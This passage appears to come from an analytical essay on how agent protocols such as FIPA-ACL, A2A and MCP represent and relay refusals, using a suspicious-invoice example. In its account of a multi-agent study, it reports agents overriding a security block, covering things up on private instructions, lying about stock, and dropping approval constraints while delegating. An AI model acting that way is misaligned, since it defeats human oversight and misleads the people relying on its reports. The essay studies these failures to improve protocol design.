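| Act | Definition, shortened | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| `refuse` | Refusing to perform an action, and explaining why | C declines to clear the invoice because the account does not match |
| `failure` | Reporting that an attempt at an action failed | The connection to the contract archive broke |
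| `not-understood` | Reporting that the sender did not understand what the other agent did | B's message uses terms that C does not know |
| `reject-proposal` | Turning down an offer during a negotiation | C offers to check the invoice for a fee, and B declines |

Despite its name, `reject-proposal` is not the counterpart of A2A's rejected state. It would come from B, and the closest match for a rejected task is `refuse`. C's objection could look like this:

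```lisp
(refuse
  :sender (agent-identifier :name agent-c)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name agent-b))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name agent-c)
        (clear-invoice inv0412))
      (account-mismatch inv0412 acct4471 acct9020))"
  :in-reply-to request7
  :protocol fipa-request
  :conversation-id december-invoices
  :ontology invoice-checking
  :language fipa-sl)
```

The content has two parts, the action that C refuses and the reason. The reason has to be a proposition (a statement that is true or false) written in a formal language such as FIPA's own SL. The `:ontology` field names the shared dictionary that defines terms such as `account-mismatch`.

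All four acts require a reason, unlike A2A's rejected state. But FIPA lets the reason for a `refuse` or a `failure` be the constant `true`, so a checker could conform without explaining anything. FIPA expects a cooperative agent to explain a refusal constructively, but does not guarantee that the receiver will understand the explanation. Support for `refuse` is also optional, since `not-understood` is the only compulsory act.

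### "Refuse" means "not feasible"

The formal definition of `refuse` is narrower than the everyday word. Slightly simplified, with *a* for the action and φ for the reason, it is:

```text
refuse(a, φ)  =  disconfirm( Feasible(a) );
                 inform( φ  and  not Done(a)  and  not Intends(Done(a)) )
```

To refuse, C first denies that it can perform the action. It then informs B that its reason for refusing is true, that it has not performed the action and that it does not intend to. FIPA's examples of reasons are that an agent lacks some information and that the requesting agent lacks sufficient privilege.

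So FIPA merges "can't" and "won't" much as A2A does. If C has the contract and could clear the invoice but declines, `refuse` is false on a strict reading, because clearing the invoice is feasible. C's developer can avoid this by making a matching account a precondition for clearing. C then sends the same label as it would for a missing contract, and only the reason differs. Since the reason is a formal expression, ordinary code can compare `account-mismatch` with `no-access`, provided B's developer uses the same dictionary.

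FIPA separates refusal from failure more clearly than A2A does. An agent that receives a `failure` can conclude that the action was feasible, at least when it was attempted, while one that receives a `refuse` can conclude that the sender considers the action infeasible. In A2A, a checker without access to the contract can report the task as either rejected or failed.

C's actual position is that it will clear the invoice once the finance director has confirmed the account, and FIPA has an act for that too. An `agree` message can include a condition, and the sender then intends to perform the action only once the condition is true:

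```lisp
(agree
  :sender (agent-identifier :name agent-c)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name agent-b))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name agent-c)
        (clear-invoice inv0412))
      (confirmed-by-phone finance-director inv0412))"
  :in-reply-to request7
  :ontology invoice-checking
  :language fipa-sl)
```

This fits better than any state in A2A, where C has to either reject the task or ask a question. A program can see that C has accepted the job and what C is waiting for. But FIPA doesn't prevent false confirmations. The specification suggests that the receiver make the condition true, for instance by sending an `inform`, so B could again tell C that the director had phoned when nobody had.

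### When C may refuse

FIPA (2002) also standardised the order in which agents send these acts. Its request protocol has three steps:

1. B sends a `request`.
2. C answers with `refuse` or `agree`. It may leave out the `agree`, for example if the work is very quick.
3. If C has agreed, it must report a `failure`, report that the work is done, or send the result.

Either agent can send `not-understood` at any point, which may end the whole exchange.

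The order is awkward for C because it discovers the wrong account only after opening the contract. If it has already sent `agree`, it can no longer refuse under this protocol and would have to report a failure or put the objection in the result. C's developer could avoid this by having C read the contract before it agrees. FIPA isn't quite consistent here. An agent that has promised to act when a future condition comes true should send `refuse` if it can no longer keep the promise. A2A handles this better because an agent can reject a task after starting work.

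FIPA's request protocol explicitly leaves out nested exchanges, such as B asking C for something while still working for A. But FIPA has two protocols for intermediary agents, one for brokers and one for recruiters.

A broker forwards a request to suitable agents and relays their answers. It may combine several answers into one, and if they conflict, it must decide whether to resolve the conflict itself or pass the answers on. FIPA warns brokers against forwarding a `failure` directly, because that would accidentally end the broker's own exchange with the requester. The concern is technical, but it gives B's developer a reason to hold back or repackage bad news from C.

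A recruiter also forwards the request, but the answers go directly to the original requester or to a "designated receiver". If B were a recruiter, C's refusal could go to A, or to an agent that works for the finance director, and B could not reword it. But someone has to arrange this in advance, and B also needs the answer because B will pay.

FIPA distinguishes two ways for an agent to pass on a statement for another. Suppose C asks B to inform A that the accounts do not match. In "strong" proxying, B must itself believe this before it informs A. In "weak" proxying, B only informs A that C wants the statement made, so B can relay a finding it doubts, attributed to C, without endorsing it. But A would have to trust B that the statement came from C, because neither the original KQML paper nor FIPA's message structure defines how to authenticate a message, as *CoordX Types* points out.

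### Meanings that nobody can check

The standard objection to these languages is that they define acts by the agents' beliefs and intentions. Under FIPA's rules, C uses `refuse` correctly only if it believes that it cannot clear the invoice and that B thinks C can, or might be able to. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* objects that most applications involve independently built agents whose beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined".

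Nobody can test whether C follows the standard without a way to determine what C believes. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) restates this criticism, arguing that a standard must be testable to count as a standard. FIPA conceded that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the formal model. Testing would be at least as hard under A2A, which deliberately hides an agent's internal workings.

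Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create instead. According to *G2CP* (2026), the point was to base meaning on social facts that others can observe. If C promises to check an invoice by Friday, for example, anyone with the messages can see on Saturday whether it kept the promise.

The objection is sound, but it matters less for `refuse` than for the formal theory as a whole. B can stop the payment without knowing what C believes, because the message contains both the label and the reason, and a program, an auditor or the director can read them. The practical harm is that two developers may use `refuse` for different things, and no test will show which of them is wrong.

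The dictionaries were probably a bigger obstacle to adoption. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) attributes FIPA-ACL's failure to the burden of its formal languages and ontologies, and to the lack of any method for reconciling two agents' vocabularies. The `:ontology` field was only a label, so `account-mismatch` in C's message means nothing to B unless both developers have installed the same definitions. Two companies that have never dealt with each other won't have. KQML split into dialects, which caused a related problem.

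According to *G2CP*, agents built on language models mostly replaced structured languages with ordinary prose. But newer proposals still bring back the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, proposes eight for such agents, including `reject` for declining a task and `failure` for reporting an error. It still defines `inform` as meaning that the sender believes something, so it has the same problem as the older languages.

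### Do callers mistake refusals for outages?

Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 agent protocols and concluded that current ones express refusal less well than older languages did. They argue that modern protocols report problems through HTTP status codes and JSON-RPC errors, which work well for a missing resource or an unavailable service, but not for an agent that declines a request because of its own policy. The caller "cannot easily tell" whether the other agent timed out, had a network error or refused. Developers then have to write their own code to find out, and tasks may go to the wrong agent or never get done.

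The argument is based on the protocols' design. The specifications are the best available test of it because the survey does not measure how often callers make this mistake.

The criticism is correct for MCP's standard fields, since a refusal and a lost connection to the contract archive both arrive as `isError: true`. B can still tell when C itself is down, because no result arrives. The survey understates the problem, because under the Tasks extension B's software may treat a refusal as a success. A tool can publish its own "refused" value, but Yuan and colleagues complain about this sort of custom arrangement.

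The criticism is only partly right for A2A. A caller can tell a rejected task from a failed one or a broken connection without reading any text. But the task state alone doesn't show whether the agent refused because of a policy or couldn't do the work, and a refusal sent as a plain message has no task state.

The survey's description of A2A may explain the overstatement. It lists pending, working, completed, failed and cancelled as examples of task states but omits "rejected", which A2A had well before the survey appeared. Its comparison table also gives both A2A and MCP full marks for error handling, which seems inconsistent with its later criticism. The marks are probably based on whether a protocol has well-defined errors, and both do. But both protocols mostly send refusals in ordinary results, so better error codes alone would not fix the problem.

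Other accounts of A2A also need checking against its specification. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* shows a sample message marked "A2A/1.0" with a `performative` field, as if A2A had adopted the older languages' message labels, but the specification defines no such field.

### IBM's protocol had no refusal either

A2A did not get its rejected state from IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which later merged into A2A. A2A already had the state before the merger, and ACP seems never to have had one.

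Descriptions of ACP are hard to reconcile, partly because several protocols share the abbreviation. The survey by Yuan and colleagues covers three, from IBM, AGNTCY and a project called AgentUnion. A fourth is the Agent Client Protocol for code editors. IBM's version also changed. The survey describes it as an ordinary web interface, while documentation from BeeAI, the open-source project that developed it, describes a pre-alpha version built on MCP. Both descriptions can be right, since BeeAI's pre-alpha page warns of fundamental changes to the protocol and its transport.

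In BeeAI, a run (one execution of an agent) can be in one of seven states: created, in-progress, awaiting, completed, cancelling, cancelled or failed. A run fails when an error occurs. C would therefore have had to report its refusal as an error or put it in the output of a completed run.

The awaiting state was ACP's counterpart to input-required. An agent could pause until the client supplied input or took an action, such as confirming a choice of restaurant. BeeAI's *Client in the loop* compares this to a human in the loop but adds that the client doesn't need to be human. That is clearer than A2A's phrase "user input", but it doesn't help C's question reach the finance director.

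### Can't the model just read the message?

FIPA's designers wrote for programs that could not understand prose. A language model can recognize "I will not clear this invoice because the account does not match" as a refusal. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a shift from parsing a label to interpreting unstructured text. Agents no longer need a rigid shared dictionary, and they can express nuances that a formal language cannot.

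C's objections show the appeal of using English. One of them is a single sentence: "The supplier's letter looks genuine, but anyone who could fake the invoice could have faked the letter." It would be very tedious to write in SL.

A formal result also suggests that a long list of labels is unnecessary. *μACP* (2026), a design for agents with limited computing resources, has only four basic verbs, including `TELL` and `ASK`. Its theorem is that these can reproduce the observable behaviour of every FIPA act with finitely many states and limited nesting. An act whose procedure has *k* states needs at most *k* messages. But the contents and order of the messages must then carry the meaning that used to be in the label, so the receiver must know the encoding. The theorem does not show that a stranger's software would recognise a refusal.

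A language model may also choose the wrong label. Yuan and colleagues warn that it could, for instance, present a proposal as a statement of fact. A model at C could similarly mark a refusal as a failure. B's model may catch the mistake if it reads the text.

A few states plus a message are therefore a reasonable design as long as a model reads every message before anything else happens. But the retry loops, dashboards and payment scripts described earlier can act before a model reads the message, so even an excellent explanation from C might not affect them. B's developer could have a model classify every reply first, but that adds a model call to each exchange and another chance to misread the objection.

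The basic format of the older languages handled this well by pairing a label for the program with a reason for whoever has to decide. That format does not need FIPA's theory of beliefs or its dictionaries. The Predict and Explain Protocol (PXP), one of the protocols in the survey, already uses a similar format for people and language models that analyse data together. Each message has a prediction, an explanation in ordinary language and one of five tags. `REFUTE` means the sender understands the other side's reasoning but disagrees with it, and `REJECT` means the sender disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation. The protocol derives the tag by comparing the two sides' predictions and explanations, so the sender doesn't choose it freely.

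## What happens to an objection when an intermediate agent relays it?

C's rejection of invoice 0412 changes the state of C's task and leaves B's task as it was. A asked B to pay the month's invoices, which opened a task on B's server. B then asked C to clear one invoice, which opened a separate task on C's server. Just after C refuses, the two records look like this:

| Task | Kept on | Client | State |
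|---|---|---|---|
| task-41, "Pay this month's invoices" | B's server | A | working |
| task-88, "Clear invoice 0412" | C's server | B | rejected |

According to Google Cloud's *Task*, a reference page for A2A, the server generates a task's identifier and creates its context. B's server has no record of task-88 unless B's code stores that identifier. Messages have a field for related tasks, so B could mention task-88 in a message to A, but no rule requires it to. Predoaia and colleagues found that neither A2A nor MCP has "super-task IDs", which would link a tree of tasks and subtasks. The two calls are just as separate in MCP.

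The objection reaches the finance director only if B includes it in its reply and A includes it in what it shows the director.

Even a careful B usually can't pass on C's "rejected" label. A asked B to pay 30 invoices, and B has paid 29. Calling that task rejected or failed would be misleading, so B will probably report it as completed, with a note about the last invoice. A's software then never receives the label, which was the part of C's reply that a program could recognise as a refusal.

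### B's six options

| What B does | What A receives | What the director can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Copies C's message | C's own words | Everything C found, if A copies it too |
| Summarises it | "One invoice has a data issue" | That there is some problem |
| Reports a failure | A failed task, perhaps without text | That something went wrong |
| Asks C again in other words | Nothing yet | Nothing, if C now clears the invoice |
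| Asks another checker | That checker's clearance | Nothing |
| Pays without a clearance | A completed task | Nothing |

All six conform to A2A. The last may well break B's instructions or the company's payment rules, but those are outside the protocol.

Several of these moves are sometimes sensible. If C misread the contract, a clearer request is the quickest remedy. Seeking a second opinion is also normal, provided B tells the other checker what C found. It becomes a problem when B keeps asking until some agent agrees and then reports only that agreement.

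Developers can already configure agents to switch to another agent or do the work themselves. CrewAI's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Protocol*, a guide to a framework for building teams of agents, describes both as ways of handling lost connections. If the developer turns off the `fail_fast` option, the framework notifies the delegating model which remote agents are unavailable, and the model can pick others or, if there are none, handle the task directly. CrewAI recommends this setting for production systems with several agents.

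The option covers connection errors, not refusals, and is good engineering for most work. A checking agent is different because the company wants someone other than the payer to look at the contract. If B takes over C's work during an outage, the contract doesn't get that separate check, and A may not be able to tell.

By default, CrewAI's delegating agent also reviews a result that the remote agent has marked as complete, and may continue the conversation. The default limit is ten turns. This helps when an answer is incomplete, but if C refuses in a task it has marked as complete, B's model has several chances to persuade C to comply.

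### From C to the director

Suppose B takes the most ordinary option and summarises. The messages might read:

| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| C | B | "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account on it changed on 1 December and does not match the contract. The finance director should confirm the new account by phone before anyone pays." |
| B | A | "I paid 29 of 30 invoices. Invoice 0412 is on hold because the supplier's bank details do not match our records." |
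| A | Director | "This month's invoices are paid, except for one that is waiting for updated supplier details." |

Each message fairly summarizes the one above it, but the director now believes that the company's records are out of date. C's objection has reached the director as a request to do what C objected to. The obvious response is to ask a colleague to enter the new account number from the invoice, after which B will pay it.

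B left out the date of the change and the phone call. A then changed "do not match" to "waiting for updated", which suggests that the invoice is right and the records are wrong. A could have asked B for more detail, and B could have fetched task-88 from C's server, but neither had an obvious reason to because B's summary read like routine administration.

### When the server changes the label

An objection can lose its label before it leaves C. *Task lifecycle*, from the healthcare AI company Corti, describes the company's A2A service, which clients can reach over JSON-RPC or plain HTTP. A JSON-RPC client can see that a task is "rejected", but over plain HTTP the service changes that state to "failed" and adds a descriptive status message. If C worked this way, two clients could receive different labels for the same decision, and the one on plain HTTP would have to read the message to find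 out what happened.

Corti's service rejects a task before the agent starts work if the customer has insufficient credits or the agent's configuration is invalid. A director who asked for an alert about every rejected task would therefore mostly learn about billing and configuration problems, rather than agents' objections.

Corti lists no transition from "working" to "rejected". The Rust library *adk-server 0.9.1* doesn't allow one either, and its transition table is described as following A2A 1.0. But A2A's definition of "rejected" also covers a rejection after work has begun, which is the point at which C discovers the wrong account. With this library, C would have to report its decision as "failed" or "canceled", or turn it into a question.

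The *A2A tasks* page in the documentation for PraisonAI, another agent framework, lists seven task states but omits "rejected". A developer who relied on that list would have no reason to write code to handle a refusal.

### When the client misreads the answer

The Ad Context Protocol is a standard for agents that buy and sell advertising. In May 2026, the documentation of AdCP's Python client included code that sorted A2A tasks roughly as follows:

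```python
if state == "completed":
    return Result(status="completed", data=last_artifact)
elif state == "failed":
    return Result(status="failed", success=False)
else:
    # meant for submitted, working and input-required
    return Result(status="submitted", success=True)
```

A rejected task is neither completed nor failed, so it ended up in the last branch, and the client reported it as submitted, with `success` set to true. In the instructions for AdCP's TypeScript library, "submitted" means the server will deliver the result later through a webhook, a web address it calls when there is an update. If B read the Python result the same way, it would wait for an update on a task that had already ended. The project has since changed the client to treat "rejected" as final.

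The same code could lose C's reasons, because it read text only from a task's artifacts, while C put its explanation in the status message. If C had reported a failure this way, B would have received only "Task failed". If C had refused in a plain message without opening a task, the client would have made the mistake Ghumare warns about and reported a completed task. It would also have omitted C's words, giving only the text "Received message response".

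The client did keep the original state in the result's metadata, so a developer who knew to look there could have found "rejected". A catch-all branch is reasonable in a protocol that may gain new states, but it would have been safer for the branch to stop on an unknown state.

Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, has a different weakness. Its Java version can drop an objection in a task's status message if the task also has an artifact. Google's *Class ResponseConverter* documents how it turns an A2A task into an event for the calling agent. It uses the last artifact if there is one, otherwise the status message or, failing that, the last message in the history.

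B's agent receives C's reasons if C sends only a status message, but if C also attaches a copy of the contract as an artifact, B's agent receives the contract without the reasons. A warning is lost in the same way if C puts it on the "completed" status and puts the clearance in an artifact. If C puts the clearance and the warning in two artifacts, B's agent receives only the later one. The safest form for this converter is a single artifact that contains the decision and all the reasons.

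The Python version of the kit has lost messages from agents further down a chain. Google's *A2A extension for improved reliability* lists "sub-agent data loss" among the problems the extension fixes. This loss occurred when the remote agent had several layers of agents beneath it. The older code could also convert a remote agent's output into "thoughts", the category the kit uses for a model's working notes. Both problems arose mainly when the two sides streamed their messages, and the fix applies only if the client requests it.

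These faults affected every kind of output, not just objections. But a missing warning is harder to notice than a missing answer, because the recipient wasn't expecting one.

A platform can also report a block as an outage. Salesforce's *Agent Service Reasoner Errors* lists an error for when a language model returns no content, which can happen because safety filters suppressed the whole response. Salesforce says the error is usually temporary and advises waiting at least two seconds before retrying, because a second attempt often succeeds. A safety filter is not an agent with reasons, and many such blocks are false alarms, but the advice would be the same if the filter was right to block C's answer.

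The code editor Cursor had a similar fault with the Agent Client Protocol. According to a reply in the forum thread *ACP: permission rejection not reported to client*, Cursor reported a tool call as completed even when it had rejected the call internally. The reply proposes "failed" as the correct status, which would be better but would still not show that Cursor had refused the call.

| What happened at the source | What the next program sees | What is lost |
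|---|---|---|
| Corti rejects a task, and the client uses plain HTTP | Failed, with a message | The label |
| C refuses after starting work, using adk-server | Failed, canceled or a request for input | The label |
| C rejects a task, and B uses AdCP's client of May 2026 | Submitted, success | The refusal, except in metadata, and any reasons in the status message |
| C refuses in a plain message to the same client | Completed, success | The refusal and all the reasons |
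| C rejects a task with a status message and an artifact, and B uses Google's Java kit | The last artifact | The reasons in the status message |
| A safety filter blocks a response at Salesforce | A "usually temporary" error | The fact that something blocked it |
| Cursor rejects a tool call | Completed | The refusal |

MCP's Tasks extension adds another row by design, since it records an `isError` result as completed.

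Some implementations avoid these problems. The automation platform in Workato's *A2A Protocol* returns the task object with its status message, artifacts and any message history, so C's reasons reach the next step intact. A small library documented in *Task lifecycle* has separate commands for rejecting a task and reporting an error. Nobody seems to have counted how many implementations keep the distinction.

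### When a model decides what to pass on

Even when the software delivers C's message complete, B's language model still decides what A needs to know. Many systems give it that role on purpose. In LangChain's documented "subagents" pattern, for instance, all routing passes through a main agent.

According to the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, a subagent can read dozens of files and return only its final message to the parent agent, which keeps the parent's working memory clear. The parent may then summarise that message in its own response, so a developer who wants the user to see the exact words has to say so in the parent's prompt. If C noted the changed account halfway through its work and ended with "Invoice 0412 cleared", B would receive only that final message.

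*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) compared three designs for agent systems and traced many of the errors to this kind of relaying. The experiment, run at the agent software company LangChain, tested how well each design copes when the agents also have tools and instructions for unrelated subjects. It used GPT-4o on the first 100 retail customer-service tasks from a modified version of the τ-bench benchmark. In one design, a supervisor delegated each task to a subagent and was the only agent that could reply to the user. In another, called a swarm, the active subagent replied to the user directly.

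The swarm did slightly better than the supervisor throughout. Fu-Hinthorn attributes the supervisor's lower scores to "translation", meaning that it restated what the subagents had written. The team then gave the supervisor a tool called `forward_message`, which sends a subagent's answer to the user without rewriting it. This reduced paraphrasing errors. Together with changes to the messages that subagents saw and to the names of the handoff tools, it raised the supervisor's performance by nearly 50%.

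That is good evidence that a model loses something when it restates a message it could have forwarded. But the test used answers to customers, not objections, each task needed only one subagent, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The `forward_message` tool also lets the supervisor choose whether to forward, so B would have to recognise that it should not shorten C's message.

### A study with real refusals

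*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) used newer models and did include objections. It examined more than 2,500 recorded runs of 488 scenarios in fields including law, sales, software and security. Each agent acted for its own principal in its own closed environment, with its own documents and credentials, and could communicate with the others only through a message hub. The agents ran on Claude Code with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, Codex with two versions of GPT-5.6, and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

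The researchers labelled the failures with automated tools, checked the important labels by hand and arrived at 20 types. One of them, "scope distortion", covers agents that drop, narrow or broaden a principal's constraints, such as price ceilings and approval gates, when they delegate work. Information can therefore also disappear on the way down the invoice chain. If the director's rule about phoning suppliers never reaches C, C may not object at all.

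The closest case to B's position comes from a sales scenario. A coordinating agent asked a legal agent whether it had approved a discount. The legal agent had approved it with conditions, including a 7% cap on renewals and at most 12 months of price protection. The coordinator never passed the record of this approval to the agent in charge of the customer database, and the final entry failed the checks for limited terms and linked evidence. A conditional approval is much like C's position on the invoice.

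Other agents received an objection and overrode it. In a software scenario, a security agent asked whether a release contained a package named in a security advisory. The release agent would not provide the file listing the packages. The security agent decided to block the release, and the release agent filed a decision to ship it anyway. The run still scored 0.88 out of 1, because the score measures the outcome and ignoring a refusal barely affects it.

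In a security scenario, an analyst's agent objected that the lead agent had isolated the wrong computer. The lead refused to change its decision. The analyst's final report named the right computer in its text, but the field for the isolated computer still contained the wrong one. A program that read only that field would have missed the disagreement that a person would have found by reading the report.

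In both of these scenarios, the agent that overrode the objection was following private instructions to cover something up. The scenarios show that a refusal does not by itself stop the agent that receives it, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary, well-meaning B would ignore C. The agents also exchanged messages directly, so the scenarios tested whether a recipient acts on an objection, not whether an intermediate agent passes it on.

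An objection can also come too late. In one legal scenario, the lead agent filed its memo after hearing from one specialist. Another specialist, who held the expert report at issue, tried to send an assessment after the channel had closed. That run scored 0.95. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that leads of larger teams more often filed before a contacted agent had replied. If B pays invoices while C is still reading contracts, C's refusal may arrive after B has paid.

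The study also found that no agent in any run fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. If A behaves the same way, it will accept B's summary, "bank details do not match our records", without opening the contract.

Some agents did respect a colleague's authority. In a scenario about releasing a data warehouse, an engineer's agent needed a sign-off from a governance agent. It could have created the sign-off file itself but waited, because a sign-off written by the engineer would be "worth nothing as a control". No one had to be persuaded when software ran a numerical comparison before each release of a model checkpoint. A failed comparison held up the release until a corrected version passed.

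Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur but not how often, partly because each model ran only in the software that suits it. They found that replacing A2A with direct relays had no systematic effect on outcomes. Neither their study nor LangChain's measures how often an intermediate agent drops a serious objection, which is the figure the director would most like to have.

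### If each relay works nine times in ten

A simple calculation shows why that number matters. Suppose each relay preserves an objection with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it survives *n* relays is 0.9ⁿ:

| Relays | Chance that the objection arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |

The invoice chain has two relays, B and A. If a third were added and each preserved 90% of the objections it received, more than a quarter would be lost. To deliver 90% of objections through three relays, each would have to preserve about 96.5%.

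The 0.9 is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful for two reasons that pull in opposite directions.

Agents in a chain often run on the same or similar models, so they may misjudge the same objections. If all three relays would drop the same tenth of objections, only the first loses any, and 90% arrive. If no two relays would drop the same objection, 70% arrive. The simple estimate of 73% is already close to that minimum, so similar judgement would mostly increase the share that arrives.

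This reasoning assumes that each relay receives the objection in its original form, but a relay may weaken the wording before passing it on. An agent that would have forwarded "nobody should pay this invoice" might well leave out "supplier details need updating". If the first relay passes on 90% of objections but weakens the wording, and the next two each pass on only 70% of what they receive, about 44% arrive.

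The average can also hide the loss of the most important objections. A chain could accurately deliver every complaint about file formats and lose the few objections that would block a payment. Because B's task is to pay invoices, its model might be more likely to explain away C's objection than a remark about a blurry scan. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by sending agents objections that differ only in whether they block the task.

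### Why B should filter some objections

An intermediate agent shouldn't necessarily forward every objection, because the recipient could miss an important one or reach it late. Suppose a company's agents hand one another 5,000 tasks a day and object to one in a hundred. If they forwarded every objection to the director, she would receive 50 a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take two and a half hours, and she might read 36 others before reaching one about a changed bank account.

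B can also resolve many objections itself. If C can't open a contract because B sent the wrong file, B should send the right one. If B already has a verifiable record that the director phoned this supplier yesterday, it can give C that record and continue.

Some objections are wrong. In one scenario in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, only one agent could access the web. Its built-in tool failed twice, so it told the others that it could not look anything up, although a simple command would have worked. The team scored zero. An intermediate agent might have saved the task by asking whether the agent had tried the command line, instead of relaying its mistaken "I cannot" word for word.

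Other objections are dishonest, particularly when the agents work for different companies. In a shopping scenario, a merchant's agent refused an order for eight tents, claiming that only two were available, although the warehouse had 40. The buyer's agent noticed that this explanation contradicted the public shipping records, but gave up on the purchase anyway. The buyer needed an agent that would challenge the refusal, and relaying it word for word would have been little help.

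An attacker could use an objection to reach the director. Suppose the forged letter from the supplier includes a telephone number "for confirmation", and C copies it into its warning. If B and A forward the warning intact, the director may phone the attacker, who will confirm the account. B could protect the director by replacing that number with the one in the contract.

Confidentiality is another reason to edit. The agents in the study often pasted whole records into messages when a single fact was enough, and some of those records were private. If A belongs to a different company from B and C, B may have to remove the supplier's account numbers before passing on C's message.

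The case for filtering is therefore strong, but it mostly supports checking, sorting and adding context to objections rather than leaving them out. Anthropic's agent kit has a filter that scans a subagent's final message before the parent agent reads it, looking for text that resembles an instruction, such as an imitation of the tags that only the kit produces. The filter disables those tags with an extra character and adds a notice at the top naming the patterns it found, but it never deletes or rewords the subagent's text. B could treat C's objection similarly, by sending it up with a note such as "I checked the contract and agree" or "C has raised this on every invoice this week".

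B could also send urgent objections at once and collect the rest in a daily list. Someone still has to decide which are urgent, and B is a poor choice because its task is to complete the payment. The director could set the threshold in advance, for example by requiring B to pass on in full any objection about a changed bank account on an invoice above 10,000 euros. But A and B would have to pass that rule down the chain unchanged, and agents in the study dropped or changed constraints, including approval gates, when they delegated work.

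## Can extensions or direct access to the task record keep an objection intact?

A2A and MCP both let developers add their own data and rules, so a developer could define a standard objection that intermediate agents have to forward unchanged. The finance director's company could also read C's record directly.

### Five protocols and six requirements

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) asked whether current protocols can support groups of agents that make decisions together. Drawing on organisational theory, multi-agent research and corporate governance standards, they derived six requirements: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail. They read the specifications of five protocols and marked each requirement as supported (two points), partial (one) or absent (none). They counted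 only what a specification defines, not what a developer could build on top of it.

| Protocol | Purpose | Partial marks | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegation of tasks | Membership | 1 |
| ACP (IBM) | Structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing of messages | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard | Records of identity and reputation | Membership, audit | 2 |

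No protocol fully supports any of the six. Voting, preservation of dissent and human escalation are absent from all five.

Preserving dissent means keeping minority positions in the output of a decision. In the invoice case, C holds the minority position and B's report to A is the output. Neither A2A nor MCP requires that report to include C's position, so "absent" is a fair mark. A2A does prevent a rejected task from changing later, but that record stays on C's server.

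The mark for human escalation is harder to defend. Kang and Diponegoro give MCP's elicitation no credit because it only requests input from a user and has no rule for sending a group's decision to a human when confidence is low or the risk is high. But they define escalation as "conditions and mechanisms" for involving a human, and elicitation provides a mechanism without the conditions, which seems to merit a partial mark. They give ACP a partial mark for deliberation because it supports negotiation between two parties, although it has no debate within a group.

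A2A's auth-required state has an even stronger case for credit because it can carry a request for human approval up a chain of agents, but Kang and Diponegoro do not discuss it. With both corrections, MCP and A2A would each score 2 out of 12.

The strict marking still has some justification, since a program can answer an elicitation without a human ever seeing it. The corrections also don't change the main finding, because neither protocol defines when an objection has to reach a person.

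Parts of the study are already out of date. It assessed the November 2025 version of MCP and based the protocol's audit mark partly on sessions, which the July 2026 release removed. It also treats ACP as a separate protocol, although ACP had merged into A2A ten months earlier.

### An extension or a new layer?

Kang and Diponegoro distinguish gaps that extensions to a protocol could fill from gaps that need a new layer of software above it. In theory, A2A extensions could cover all six requirements, but they found that nobody had proposed one as of June 2026. MCP would be awkward to extend because every agent would have to act as both client and server, and the protocol keeps no lasting record of a group. They conclude that governance needs its own layer rather than another protocol feature.

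For A2A, this conclusion goes further than the paper's analysis supports, because if extensions could define all six requirements, a new layer is only one option.

C also needs much less than they are asking for. An objection to one invoice takes only a few fields and a rule about forwarding them, without the members, rounds and quorum of a vote. Their sample messages already come close to this. One records a dissenting agent's position and reasons, and another sends a decision to a vice-president with the dissent attached.

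### How extensions work

Anyone can define an A2A extension, according to A2A's guide to them. Each has a web address as its identifier, and its author should publish the rules at that address. C would declare the extension on its agent card:

```json
"capabilities": {"extensions": [
  {"uri": "https://example.org/objection/v1",
   "description": "Sends objections as records that clients must forward unchanged",
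   "required": true}]}
```

B activates the extension by putting the same address in the `A2A-Extensions` header of its request. Extensions are normally optional, and a client can ignore any it doesn't recognize. But if C sets `required` to true, C's server MUST return an error to any client that does not declare support.

An extension can publish extra data on the agent card, impose stricter rules on existing messages, or add new methods. It may not add fields to A2A's core objects or values to its fixed lists, because other software checks those types and might break, according to A2A's 2025 documentation. An extension therefore has to add a new state as a note in the `metadata` beside an existing state. In the guide's example, an agent's state is "working" and its metadata adds that it is generating an image. C could mark a rejection as "unwilling" or "unable" in the same way, which would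 separate the two meanings that A2A's rejected state combines.

Companies use extensions. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one from the communications company Twilio that publishes an agent's response delay, so that other agents can choose a fast agent for a phone call. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, has an early version of its own extension.

MCP has two similar mechanisms. Requests and results can carry additional data in a `_meta` field, with keys such as `io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo`. According to MCP's changelog, clients and servers have also been able to list the extensions they support among their capabilities since July 2026. An extension can add substantial functionality, as the Tasks extension does. If a client does not support objections, C could plausibly return MCP's error for a missing capability.

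### One objection record

The record for invoice 0412 could have six fields:

```json
{"objector": "agent-c",
 "objectsTo": "Payment of invoice 0412, 48,000 euros",
 "grounds": "The bank account changed on 1 December and does not match the contract.",
 "requestedAction": "Confirm the new account by phone, using the number in the contract.",
 "intendedReader": "finance director",
 "forwardUnchanged": true}
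```

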